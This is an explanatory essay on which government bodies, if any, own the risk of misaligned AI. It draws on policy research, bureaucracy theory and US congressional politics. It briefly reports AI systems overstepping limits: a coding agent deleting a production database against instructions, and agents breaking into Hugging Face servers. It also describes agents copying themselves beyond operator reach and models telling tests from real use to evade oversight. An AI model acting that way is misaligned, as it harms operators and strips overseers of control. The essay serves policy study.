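# Whether any government body is responsible for the risk of misaligned AI

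## What it means for a government body to own a risk

Governments usually deal with a danger by making a particular body responsible for it. Police and prosecutors handle fraud, security services handle the spread of weapons, and consumer regulators handle products that injure people. A body owns a risk if it must assess the risk, set rules for it, watch for it, respond to it and answer for the result. A recognised risk that no body has a duty to manage is an orphan.

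At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments listed both misuse and "issues of control" among the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. This is according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the summit. Some people in AI policy argue that government bodies already own the risk of misuse, but that none owns the risk of AI systems acting against everybody's intentions. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what it means to own a risk.

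### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as by having a chatbot write ten thousand fraudulent emails.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe a small laboratory experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, then moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal from its training, although nobody had told it to go there or tampered with it.

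Loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, restrain or stop it. An AI agent here is a model connected to tools that let it act on computer systems over many steps. If an agent copied itself to machines its operator could not reach, and the copy kept working after the operator switched off the original, the operator would have lost control of it.

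Misalignment and loss of control are often discussed together, but either can occur without the other. The coin agent was misaligned, but anyone could have switched it off. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, argue that a plain malfunction with no unintended goal behind it could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved the alignment problem.

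Cases that border on misuse are harder to classify. Suppose a company gives an agent a legitimate task and the agent breaks into another firm's servers to finish it, much as OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. This is not misuse, because the user asked for nothing wrong, but breaking into a computer is a crime, and police forces have units for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts AI harms by whose intent drives them. It would class the break-in as misalignment if the agent knew that its developer would object, and as a mistake if it did not. According to the paper, standard safety engineering should deal with most mistakes, but a misaligned system should be treated as an adversary. An official would therefore have to work out what the agent "knew", using logs and any reasoning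 it wrote down, before deciding which kind of problem it was.

A person can also deliberately release an AI system from human control. Bengio and colleagues mention malice and the belief that humans should have less control over AI as motives. Such a case would begin as misuse and end as loss of control, so a government that had given the two risks to different departments would need them to agree on when responsibility passes from one to the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want may also do what malicious people want. A body responsible only for reducing misalignment might therefore make another body's job harder without noticing.

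### How much control must people lose?

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that loss of control has no agreed definition. The existing definitions differ mostly in how bad a situation must be to count.

Bengio and colleagues set a high bar: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets a lower one. It concerns humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition about how hard recovery must be. Stix and colleagues try both wordings on a real incident, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Under the European wording that arguably counts. Under the safety report's it does not, because people regained control easily.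 (They were working from the report's 2025 edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 wording lets in some disasters that people could recover from at great expense, though still not a deleted database.)

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, may set the lowest bar for what counts as loss of control. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. In the text as Stix and colleagues quote it, a system qualifies if it meets any one of several conditions, including operating beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Much ordinary bad software behaviour would meet that condition. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, also requires that the system stray so far from its authorized constraints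 that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the outcome. The institute adds warning levels from 0 to 5 so that an agency can act earlier. At level 1, troubling behaviour has appeared only in research settings. At level 2, isolated incidents have occurred in real use or several research findings agree. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work.

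Stix and colleagues think it a mistake to look for a single line at all. They read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that could count as loss of control under at least one of four official or consensus definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From these they derived three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below about $1.4 billion in losses. That is a threshold of $1 billion from a 2011 US assessment of national-level risks, adjusted for inflation.
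- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example.

The chart behind this is less precise than it looks, because the researchers used the same dollar estimate for both of its axes, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The scenarios are mostly imagined catastrophes, and even the least expensive of the 12 comes to about $30 billion, so none of them is a Deviation. The deleted database, a real incident, belongs in that category. The researchers also call the boundaries between degrees inexact. The degrees still seem useful as a vocabulary, and Apollo Research's public summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), concludes that each one calls for different legal obligations and a different operational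 response.

The definition of loss of control also affects who should own the risk. If an AI deleting a database counts, loss of control is a frequent commercial nuisance, and its natural owner is the regulator that already supervises the company. If only Bounded events count, the risk looks like one for civil-emergency planners and the security side of government. Nobody will be able to respond after a Strict event, so only a body that can intervene while companies are still building the system could own that risk.

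*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that writers on loss of control rarely say what control is, and defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would be met anyway don't count, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Under this definition, being in control requires the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with obstacles; and an organisation whose parts work towards roughly the same ends.

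On this account, control is always relative to a particular actor and level. When a delivery driver steals the lorry, the driver is in control and the company is not. Humans can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. In an example from Chin and colleagues, AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms courts, which can then no longer serve their purpose. This account is useful for identifying what has gone wrong, but less useful for assigning responsibility. If every institution that AI prevents from reaching its goals has lost control, then nearly every ministry owns part of the risk, and it becomes hard to say what it would mean for the risk to have no owner.

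### Remit, power, mission and the five duties

People use "responsible" without distinguishing between a body's remit, its statutory powers and its mission. A body's remit is the set of matters that law or government decision assigns to it. Its statutory powers are what legislation lets it do to people without their consent, such as demand documents, enter a building, forbid a sale or impose a fine. Its mission is the less formal purpose that its leaders use to set priorities and its staff use to judge whether they are doing well. A body can have a remit but no statutory powers to carry it out. It can also have a power that covers AI companies but never use it on them, because nobody who works there sees AI as part of the body's mission.

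In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) carries out all five duties of an owner. It assesses hazards by studying accident and incident data. It sets the rules that aircraft designs, airlines and pilots must meet. It watches the industry through inspectors and compulsory reports. It responds to problems, if necessary by grounding a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes. It also answers for the result. After those crashes, its leaders had to explain to Congress why they had certified the aircraft.

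Even here, more than one body owns the risk. The National Transportation Safety Board, which cannot write the rules, investigates accidents and recommends changes, so the FAA does not assess its own work. The board also investigates crashes involving automated systems on the road. When an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the board was responsible for finding out what had happened and had the authority to get the data. Chin and colleagues recount that the board's investigators found the driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but had failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian or predict her path.

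A formal duty is of little use if nobody is at work to carry it out. In another case that Chin and colleagues collect, the Swiss air force had the remit, the mission and the aircraft, but in 2014 it operated only during business hours. When an incident occurred outside those hours, Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians.

Britain has put in writing some of what owning a risk involves. It assigns risks to lead government departments, and an update on the UK Government's response to the Covid-19 inquiry describes central plans for each catastrophic risk, which the Cabinet Office has written with those departments. The plans set indicative thresholds at which the Cabinet Office takes over the response, and describe the roles and data it would need. Most of this concerns response, and a department can have an excellent emergency plan for a hazard without having any authority over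 the companies that create it.

### Three points at which an owner might have to act

A frontier model can cause harm before anyone outside the developer has heard of it. During training and internal use, it runs on the developer's own machines, where it may write code for its successor. Stix and colleagues count AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, alongside the military and critical infrastructure. Because the model is not yet on sale, a regulator whose powers begin when a product reaches the market cannot act. A body that owned the risk at this stage would need information from inside the company about what the model can do, what it has access to, and what happened when it misbehaved.

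Public release is more familiar ground. The body that owns the risk can require tests, attach conditions or refuse permission. It can also regulate the conditions in which the model operates rather than the model itself. Stix and colleagues recommend this approach because they consider the science of measuring dangerous capabilities immature. Officials would examine where the system is deployed, what resources it can access and what it may do without asking. A grid regulator could apply this to an AI agent in a control room without a theory of misalignment. Tests before release can miss a dangerous tendency until customers have the system, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report.

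Gruetzemacher sets out four stages for handling a system that is acting outside its operator's control: detect the incident, verify it, respond, and recover. The response begins with containment, which cuts off the things the system depends on, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation then removes the threat. The order matters because if officials lift containment while copies of the system survive, they will face the same threat again.

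The method of containment depends on the kind of incident. For accidental loss of control, such as trading agents reacting to one another in a runaway loop, Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit-breakers like those on a stock exchange, and thinks governments could install them now with little political difficulty. For an adversarial system, one that works to defeat the response, he proposes escalating measures that end with shutting down power supplies and accepting enormous collateral damage. A financial or energy regulator could plausibly own the circuit-breakers, but the most extreme measures need authorization at the level of national security. His framework leaves out detection and verification, which is a large omission for the question of ownership, because someone has to determine the kind of incident before anyone can know which body is responsible for it.

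### The argument that misalignment is an orphan

With the terms fixed, the argument itself is short.

1. Misuse of AI fits the missions of bodies that already exist.
2. Misalignment fits the mission of no existing body.
3. Governments neglect risks that have no owner.
4. Therefore governments neglect misalignment.

The conclusion does not logically depend on premise 1, but the premise provides a contrast that can be checked. If it is true, governments should be doing visibly more about criminals who use chatbots than about chatbots with unintended goals. The short form of the argument also leaves out a necessary assumption, that a risk has no owner if it fits no body's mission. A legislature can give a body a duty that fits its mission badly. Judging neglect also requires a comparison, and a fair one would be with the money, staff, legal powers and rehearsals that the same government gives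 to a danger it rates as equally grave.

Premise 1 would fail if there were serious kinds of misuse that no existing body has to deal with. Mass manipulation of opinion that breaks no law may be one. The premise would also be doubtful if the police and the security services were responsible for dealing with AI-assisted crime but could not in practice investigate it.

Premise 2 would fail if a law or a government decision had given misalignment or loss of control to a named body, and that body treated it as part of its purpose. Some facts count against the premise. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the British Parliament, Jarvis (2026) said that the science department's register of AI risks includes loss-of-control scenarios. When a member asked how the government coordinates its preparedness for such scenarios, Narayan (2026), in a further written answer also titled *Artificial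 Intelligence*, pointed to research at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The register and the research are both forms of assessment, which is one of the five duties. In California, Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents that developers must identify, respond to and report, so somebody there at least receives the reports. By contrast, a CNN report that the local station KEYT carried in August 2026 found little consensus in the White House about who is ultimately responsible for overseeing AI. This supports the premise only loosely, because it concerns AI oversight as a whole.

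Historical cases would count against premise 3 if governments managed an orphan risk well, or if they neglected a risk with a clear owner as badly as they neglect orphan risks. Cases of the second kind would be more damaging, because they would suggest that something other than the lack of an owner causes the neglect. Jonathan Wiener's theory that people neglect catastrophes too rare to learn from, for example, would apply to an AI disaster whether or not an agency was responsible for the risk.

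## Why rare catastrophes create little demand for an owner

Voters rarely ask a government to protect them from something that has never happened. Wiener (2016) built a theory of political neglect around this problem in *The tragedy of the uncommons* and contrasted it with the better-known tragedy of the commons.

Overfishing is a typical tragedy of the commons. A crew that takes more fish keeps the whole catch but shares the damage to the stock with everybody else, so every crew has a reason to overfish even though all of them lose when the stock collapses. The crews do get some warning, because catches shrink and prices rise. In a 2005 review of two books on catastrophe, Wiener pointed out that societies often respond to such signals in time, and gave as one success the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals.

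A rare catastrophe may give no such signal. It can arrive suddenly and leave little chance to respond, so people misjudge and mismanage a harm they have never seen. AI has some of this problem and some of a commons problem, in which each developer gains by being early while everybody shares the risk. Better public understanding of rare events would not solve the commons problem.

### The causes of neglect

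People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates it with the letter R. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people guess the opposite because words that begin with R are easier to recall. The same habit leads people to treat a danger as negligible when there are no examples of it to recall. Wiener calls this the "unavailability heuristic."

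This effect seems to depend on whether people have seen the event happen to somebody, since rarity alone does not produce it. Yudkowsky also describes a 1978 study in which people severely overestimated how often rare causes of death occur. Plane crashes, for example, are rare, but everybody can picture one. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research, describes the result as people preparing too little before a disaster and overreacting after it.

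Wiener's next cause is "mass numbing". Wiener (2020) argues in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* that the most extreme catastrophes are too massive to arouse the sympathy people tend to feel for an individual victim. Slovic, Zionts and colleagues (2010) ask in *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* why people and their governments repeatedly fail to react to genocide. Genocides happen and newspapers report them, so lack of experience cannot be the only cause of numbness.

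The last cause is "underdeterrence". Much of the law deters harm by threatening people with penalties afterward. A company worth $50 billion can't pay more than $50 billion in damages, so any harm beyond that costs its shareholders nothing. An extreme enough catastrophe would leave no court to hear the claim. Viscusi and Zeckhauser likewise find that bargaining, regulation and liability often work poorly against losses that are rare and extreme.

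Wiener therefore thinks that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason to act early than uncertainty, which people who favour precaution usually cite. A regulator that is uncertain about a new drug can license it for a small group of patients, watch what happens and then revise the licence, but it could not revise anything after human extinction. He limits the argument to extreme cases because governments can still handle a regional disaster by combining prevention with learning.

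### Who worries, and who says so

The public usually worries more than experts about familiar dangers, but Wiener claims that experts worry more about rare catastrophes. A likely reason is that experts can use models and calculations instead of relying on remembered examples. Earthquake research cited in *High impact low probability events* offers a modest parallel, since building owners played down protective measures compared with engineers. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* mentions two surveys in which a slight majority did not expect humanity to go extinct. Most of the people who did expect it thought it was at least 500 years away.

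If Wiener is right, the demand for an owner has to come from experts, and experts may keep quiet. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found people reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasting resources if nothing happened. The effect appeared among local policymakers and AI researchers as well as in general samples, and it was stronger when the person warning would be held responsible for the judgement. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single owner, because that body would be held responsible for the judgement.

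### The arithmetic of a four-year term

A minister could hear the warning, understand it perfectly and still do nothing. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it happens during a four-year term is

1 − 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.004,

or about 0.4%. (Over a century it is about 9.5%.) Suppose also that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and that an agency costing $100 million a year would halve the yearly chance. The agency would then prevent an expected loss of $500 million a year, five times what it costs. On a plain cost-benefit test, the government should set it up.

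A minister who cares only about re-election would gain little from the agency, which cuts the chance of a catastrophe during her term from 0.4% to 0.2%. Even if a catastrophe would turn a certain win into a certain loss, the agency would raise her chance of re-election by only 0.2 percentage points. If spending the same $400 million on hospitals would raise it by more, she would choose hospitals. Voters would almost certainly not punish her for this, because there is a 99.6% chance that no catastrophe happens during her term even without the agency. She would also get little credit for choosing the agency, since voters can't tell a disaster that somebody prevented from one that was never going to happen.

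A worse catastrophe would not change her mind. If it cost $10 trillion, the agency would be worth fifty times its price, but she could still lose only one election. She might do something cheap instead, such as commissioning a review or adding the danger to a risk register. An entry in a register is therefore weak evidence that a risk has an owner.

Everyone in this example judges the probabilities correctly, so better information would not fix the problem. Unlike the minister in the example, real ministers care about more than staying in office, and some would fund the agency because they thought it was right.

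### Nathan and Hyams's interviews

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews with 16 people whose work covered the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from civil society groups and companies. Nathan and Hyams started with contacts they trusted and found more people through them. The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams asked open questions about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance dealt with them, and what stood in the way of doing better.

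Many interviewees thought existing arrangements were inadequate. A person who had written AI policy was not sure what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. In late 2019, months before Covid-19 spread around the world, a senior expert who had advised governments feared that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had happened, just as the United States had rethought its approach to threats after September 11.

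On time horizons, the same expert, an epidemiologist, said that Public Health England and the US Centers for Disease Control struggled to get steady funding because emergencies look like unpredictable exceptions. An intergovernmental civil servant said that international officials respond to mandates from member states, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies that want bigger budgets. A former government researcher put more of the blame on a lack of time, and compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

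The interviewees had less to say about who should be responsible. Nathan and Hyams conclude that catastrophic risk is often neglected almost by accident, because officials are overstretched and have no agreed vocabulary for it. One interviewee described a health ministry asking the treasury for "preparedness" money and discovering that the word has no standard definition in budgeting. Interviewees did not bring up new institutions, such as commissions for future generations, unprompted. Several put more hope in codes of conduct, standards and research funding outside government.

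The remark about public health funding complicates the claim that governments neglect risks because no body owns them. By that account, Public Health England and the Centers for Disease Control lacked steady funding, even though they had a clearer responsibility for epidemics than any body has for misalignment. But another interviewee thought that a policy area gains some protection against cuts once it has resources and a coherent programme. Perhaps an owner keeps a risk on the agenda without getting it properly funded.

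Nathan and Hyams also distinguish between neglect that happens because governments overlook a risk and neglect that comes from elections or from economic and military competition. A new agency could plausibly correct the first kind, but it would have much more trouble with a government that believed it was in a race.

Sixteen people recruited through personal networks cannot represent policymakers in general, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim otherwise. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT existed, so they are a poor guide to how much attention governments give AI now.

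### How well the theory fits misalignment

Wiener's theory works best for events that happen either completely or not at all, but misalignment can also cause partial failures. When an agent deletes a company's database, or a group of agents breaks into Hugging Face, people can investigate what went wrong. Wiener recommends learning from near-misses. In Stix and colleagues' terms, his theory applies fully to Strict loss of control, which is permanent, and hardly at all to a Deviation, which people can learn from soon afterwards.

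Officials could still draw the wrong lesson from incidents that do no lasting damage. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* reports that warnings can work less well on people who have already had safe experience with a rare risk. An official who has seen twenty misbehaving agents shut down without lasting damage may not take a warning about the twenty-first seriously. The incidents are also a skewed sample, because they involve only systems that somebody caught. A system that hid its behavior well might give officials no experience to learn from until it was too late.

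It is also doubtful that an AI catastrophe is rare in Wiener's sense. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. Even in a scenario where companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards, the experts put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk, and above 10% for five of them. The study discusses these figures over a five-year period. A 5% chance over five years is about 4% over a four-year term, ten times the figure in the example above, and even a selfish minister might take some notice. However, the study describes the experts' judgements as consistent with forecasting platforms only to within an order of magnitude. If the true figure were ten times lower, the chance over a minister's term would be about 0.4%, the same as in the example.

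Polling is another difficulty for the theory. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 51% of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the AI experts Pew surveyed. The public is the more worried group, as it is with familiar dangers. However, a question about daily life covers jobs, fake images and much else, so it does not measure fear of misalignment, and people who worry about AI may still vote on other issues, such as food prices. More than half of each group worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, which shows a demand for regulation but not for any particular owner of the risk.

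So the theory seems to explain well why governments would neglect the most extreme outcomes, but it seems a poor explanation of why they would neglect milder ones. If no government body is responsible for milder incidents either, public indifference is probably not the main reason for the lack of an owner. Other possible reasons are competition between developers and between countries, and gaps between the responsibilities of existing agencies.

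### Precautions that create other risks

Wiener does not think governments should take every precaution they can imagine. In his 2005 review, he notes that the number of conceivable catastrophes grows without limit as one considers lower probabilities, which makes it nearly impossible to set priorities. A precaution against one catastrophe can also cause another. His examples include the invasion of Iraq, which might disarm state-backed terrorists but might also recruit new ones and create chaos in which somebody steals biological weapons.

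Car airbags are a smaller, better documented case. Wiener recounts that they were saving adults but killing children. The solution was to require children to sit in the back and to introduce airbags that adjust how they deploy. He calls this a "risk-superior move", one that reduces several risks together instead of trading one for another.

AI precautions could misfire in similar ways. A rule that confined the most capable models to a few closely guarded companies might make a runaway agent less likely but also give those companies, or the government supervising them, a dangerous amount of power. Delaying a model that is good at finding software flaws would also delay people who want to use it to fix them.

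Wiener attributes this kind of blindness partly to "mission-driven agencies", sometimes with narrow legal authority, and partly to fragmented institutions. An agency whose only mission was to prevent misalignment would be mission-driven in this sense. Wiener's suggested remedies include giving agencies legal authority to consider all the effects of their decisions, and creating a council of risk analysts to look ahead and resolve trade-offs between agencies. An owner for misalignment might therefore need a remit wider than misalignment, or a body above it that could overrule it.

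## Why agencies leave gaps between their remits

A risk can have no agency responsible for it even when politicians want something done, because the agencies that could take it on may not want to. In *Bureaucracy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1989) looked at organisations ranging from the military to the Postal Service and argued that each builds a culture around its critical tasks. Officials may resist a new task that conflicts with that culture, even when it comes with money.

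One of Wilson's examples is the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions. In a retelling by davekasten, a policy consultant and blogger, the staff took such pride in getting cheques to pensioners that they cheered when the agency extended their hours to nights and weekends. Then the agency also had to run disability benefits, which meant deciding who qualified and turning others away. It missed deadlines, morale collapsed, and it fought with Congress for years. According to *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, the new task nearly tore apart an agency that had worked well. Wilson also writes that the FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because drug trafficking cannot be solved the way a kidnapping can, and that the Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget.

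This seems to conflict with the common view that bureaucrats try to expand their agencies. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) describes agency executives as guarding their turf and trying to preserve their autonomy. Executives can guard their turf and still turn down new tasks if they care more about autonomy than about size. An FBI director, for example, could keep a rival agency from investigating kidnappings and also decline to take on narcotics cases.

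But reluctance alone doesn't create a gap. The attorney general gave the FBI authority over drug crime in 1982, and the Agriculture Department still runs food stamps. Once someone with authority assigns an agency a job, the agency has it even if it doesn't want it, and the more likely problem is that it does the job badly. Biber (2009) argues in *Too Many Things to Do* that agencies systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more easily measured ones. The workplace-safety inspectors Wilson described, for example, wrote up minor breaches of clear rules and neglected more important health hazards that were harder to measure.

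Preventing misalignment would probably be a bad goal to add to an existing agency, on both of Biber's criteria. An agency that stopped an AI system from pursuing an unintended goal would often have nothing to count, whereas a police force can count arrests. The goal would also conflict with the work of any ministry whose main job is to help the AI industry grow. Critics made a similar complaint about Japan's nuclear safety agency after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, because it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

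Lee (2019) argues that there are drawbacks both to having every agency stick to its core mission and to having Congress assign each new problem as it comes up. Agencies that put the core mission first pay selective attention to everything else, and Congress has to keep delegating responsibilities to new or existing agencies. A problem may be no agency's responsibility until Congress assigns it.

### When several bodies could act

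A problem can be more likely to go unaddressed when more agencies could take it on. The law professor William Buzbee calls this a "regulatory commons". When a problem spans many regulators' remits, none of them is likely to be blamed for ignoring it. A regulator that does act cannot control the others, whose decisions may make its rules ineffective, so anyone who wants political credit has little reason to take on the problem.

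Suppose an AI agent working for a bank copies itself onto another company's servers. A banking regulator could treat this as a failure of the bank's internal controls, a cybersecurity agency could treat it as an intrusion, and a consumer regulator could treat the agent as a defective product. If none of them acts, each can plausibly say it thought the case belonged to another agency.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple version of this problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. Any one of n bodies can deal with a problem, but loses c by doing so. If at least one acts, they all gain b, which is larger than c. If none acts, they all gain nothing. Each would rather another body acted, but would act itself if it knew nobody else would.

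They choose at the same time, without talking. Let q be the chance that a given body stays out. A body that acts gets b − c for certain. A body that waits gets b unless all the others wait too, so on average it gets b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In the mixed equilibrium, where every body acts with the same probability and none can do better by changing its behaviour, these two amounts must be equal:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.

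The chance that all n stay out is qⁿ, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are:

| Bodies able to act | Chance that a given body acts | Chance that none acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

A single body would always act, because b is larger than c. Adding bodies raises the chance of a gap, but never above 20%, the value of c/b. (The model also produces duplication. With two bodies, both act 64% of the time.)

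The ratio of cost to benefit matters more here than the number of bodies. If c/b is 0.8, the chance that nobody acts is 64% with two bodies and rises only to 78% with ten. Judging by Wilson's examples, the ratio could well be high for a task like misalignment. The cost to an agency includes disruption to the work its staff care about, and the benefit in the model is only what the agency itself values, which may be much less than the benefit to the public. If the cost exceeds that benefit, even a body with no one else to rely on will not act, so cutting the number of candidates to one would not help.

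The most obvious difference between these bodies and real agencies is that somebody can give real agencies orders. A president can direct an executive department, and a legislature can write a duty into law. Such an order may need little enforcement. The game has other equilibria in which one particular body always acts and the rest rely on it, and naming a lead agency picks out one of these. The lead agency knows that nobody else will step in, so it has a reason to act if its benefit from acting exceeds its cost. Otherwise, somebody has to enforce the order, and Biber's worry about poor performance applies again.

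Agencies can also check with each other whether anyone has acted, which should make a gap less likely than in the model. But the model assumes that one volunteer is enough. A body that can test an AI system but cannot stop its release could volunteer and still leave the problem unsolved. A presidential order would not fix this either, because a president cannot give an agency statutory powers that Congress has withheld.

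### Responsibility in pieces

A problem can also have several partial owners by design. "The Interior Department is in charge of salmon while they're in freshwater," President Obama complained in 2011, and the Commerce Department took over in saltwater. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, quote the speech and show that such arrangements turn up in nearly every area of American regulation. They dislike the usual word for them, "redundancy", because the agencies rarely do exactly the same thing. They distinguish four arrangements:

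- Overlapping functions, in which two agencies do essentially the same job. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law.
- Related assignments, in which agencies do the same kind of work on different products or sectors. The Agriculture Department sets safety standards for meat, while the Food and Drug Administration covers most other food.
- Interacting assignments, in which agencies with different missions have to cooperate. Border guards work on land that conservation agencies manage.
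- Concurrence requirements, in which several agencies must approve the same project, such as a power line across federal land, so any of them can block it.

A gap is most likely under related assignments, because every agency can do its own part properly while nobody is responsible for the whole. American financial regulation before 2010 is the most relevant example for a risk that crosses sectors. Five federal agencies supervised different parts of the industry, and critics complained that they duplicated each other's work and left some non-bank institutions unregulated. Congress responded by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that deals with risks to the whole financial system. Congress kept most of the existing regulators, and Freeman and Rossi report that sharing information and coordinating remained difficult.

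Federal water management has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers control water supplies, the Fish and Wildlife Service protects fish, and the Environmental Protection Agency protects water quality. Under the law, the system is supposed to do all of this, but no agency is responsible for making sure that it does.

Lawmakers may divide a job because several agencies have useful expertise, or because each lawmaker wants a share to go to an agency that answers to his or her own committee. A split can also be a compromise, for example when lawmakers want car-emission rules that protect the environment without hurting carmakers too much. The EPA alone might write rules too strict for a majority to accept, and a transport agency alone might write rules that are too weak. Giving the job to both can produce rules that enough lawmakers prefer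 to having no new ones. Other splits happen by accident when successive Congresses add powers to older laws without working out how those powers will interact.

Freeman and Rossi don't settle on one explanation, but they think the cause of a split in responsibility between agencies affects how easy it is to repair. Members of Congress might welcome help fixing an accidental split but resist undoing one that brings them credit. Even accidental splits tend to last, because committees are reluctant to give up oversight and agencies defend their budgets.

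The extent of the sharing also suggests that the volunteer's dilemma understates how often agencies step forward, at least on problems that already fall partly within their remits. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites research finding that the average American law delegates powers to almost three executive agencies. It also reports that most policymaking between agencies is voluntary rather than formally required by Congress or the president.

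### Who in Congress handles AI

Congress, which would have to name a body responsible for the risk, is itself divided into committees. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training, workforce programmes and safety rules for the largest models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if the two representatives had filed it as one bill.

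They split it into 11 bills instead and sent each to the committee that handled its subject. The House Science Committee passed its bills in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Safety rules for the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the bills into one for a vote in December.

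Committee boundaries explain why the authors split up the draft. They don't explain as well why the safety rules lagged behind, because the plan to override state AI laws was drawing strong opposition and could have delayed a bill in any committee.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, which let them organise the new Congress differently. Hakeem Jeffries, who was set to become speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, a special panel for a single subject. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the news outlet Semafor then found some of the future committee chairs campaigning against such a panel because they did not want to lose subjects to it. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the Democratic leadership election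 to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position.

Unlike Wilson's FBI, these committee leaders wanted jurisdiction over the subject, or at least didn't want anyone else to have it. Freeman and Rossi give an earlier example from the 2009 climate bill, when the chair of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that the Agriculture Department, not the EPA, certify the emissions savings that farmers could sell.

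While the committee leaders were defending their jurisdictions, other members formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran lead it, and more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined by the end of November. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the members plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes themselves and inform Congress's response.

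A caucus has volunteered for a limited version of the job. It is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas, so it will have to ask companies for data, whereas crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board can demand it. The caucus could still be useful if companies want to cooperate, but it would be least useful when a company has something to hide.

### Unclaimed or divided

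When people complain that nobody is in charge of a risk, they may mean that no agency claims responsibility for it, or that many agencies each claim part of it.

If no agency claims a risk, somebody has to create a duty to deal with it and attach powers and money to that duty. Wilson's work suggests that adding the duty to an unwilling agency may go badly. davekasten counts preparing for threats from superintelligent programs among the jobs that might not fit existing agencies. He leans towards setting up new agencies that want the work, but admits that he doesn't know how to persuade Congress to do it.

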